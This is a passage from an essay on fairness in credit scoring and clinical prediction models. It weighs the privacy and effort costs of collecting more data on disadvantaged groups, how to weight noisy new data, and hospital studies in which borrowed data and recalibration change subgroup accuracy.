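None of this shows which borrowers gain. A lender can adopt a new score without any tenant's rent reaching the credit bureaus, and a rent record helps tenants who paid on time and hurts those who didn't. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released the new scores for about 2013 to 2025 so that others can test them (Nunes, 2026, *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*). Independent researchers could use such data to check whether the new scores rank minority or low-income borrowers more accurately. But mortgage records show only how approved borrowers repaid, so they can't show how the scores would affect people with no usable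 file, who have the most to gain. Blattner and Nelson's mortgage study is a reason for caution, since adding payday-loan records didn't narrow the gap.

### Objections to collecting more

Collecting extra data only about a disadvantaged group means watching that group more closely. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that this makes the group give up privacy in exchange for fair treatment, while the better-off group keeps its privacy. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) suggests that organisations can instead collect the extra features from everyone. That spreads the burden but increases it overall, and it may narrow the gap less. In Reich's model, better data on both groups narrows the gap, but closing it takes greater precision for the lower group. Letting applicants choose whether to share their records is a better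 but incomplete solution, because lenders may take a refusal as a bad sign.

Data collection also takes people's time and effort. In the example with 13 applicants, eight people hand over their bills and about four of them get nothing in return. The best defence of the check is that none of the eight would have got a loan without it. This defence holds only if the lender pays for the checks and checks only those applicants for whom the result could change the decision.

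New data can be noisy. Suppose applicants' true quality has a variance of 1 and a credit score measures it with an error variance of 4.84, as for group B in the lending example. A lender adds a rent record with an error variance of 20. If the lender weights each measure according to its error variance, the combined error variance falls to 3.9. If it gives both equal weight, the error variance rises to 6.2, worse than with the credit score alone. So a lender should estimate the weights from how well the new data predict repayment, preferably within each group. Weighting doesn't help if the data are wrong in a consistent direction, for example if landlords are more likely to report missed payments than on-time ones.

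The best-supported objection is that the extra data usually come from somewhere else. *When More is Less* (2023) found that adding a second hospital's data to a model's training set lowered performance for the worst-off group in 43% of cases, even though the added data came from the hospital where the model was then tested. If a disease is more common at one hospital than at the other, a model can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

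Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained intensive care models for each of 12 US hospitals on 1,000 of its patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy for White and Black patients, and nearly every addition reduced it for patients recorded as "other". The number of patients the added hospital had from a group did not predict whether accuracy would improve for that group, and neither did the change in the group's share of the data or the similarity between the two hospitals' patients.

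Some of this unpredictability is probably chance. Tan and colleagues tested each model on 400 patients, so the result for a group with 40 of them has a standard error of about 6 points. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports that adding data from three other hospitals raised the worst group's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 at one hospital and lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at another. Those figures match 7/12, 10/12, 9/12 and 6/12, and the paper itself suggests that small samples may explain the changes.

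Tan and colleagues did find one good predictor: accuracy was higher for groups in which the model predicted about the right number of positive cases. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts 10 percentage points too many positives must be wrong about at least 10% of patients. But it suggests a remedy, because recalibrating the model's probabilities can correct the number of predicted positives. Adding data and recalibrating together worked better than either alone. An organisation that borrows data should therefore keep some of the target group's cases out of training, recalibrate on part of them, and use the borrowed data only if they reduce the error on the rest. This is harder for smaller groups, which have fewer cases to spare.
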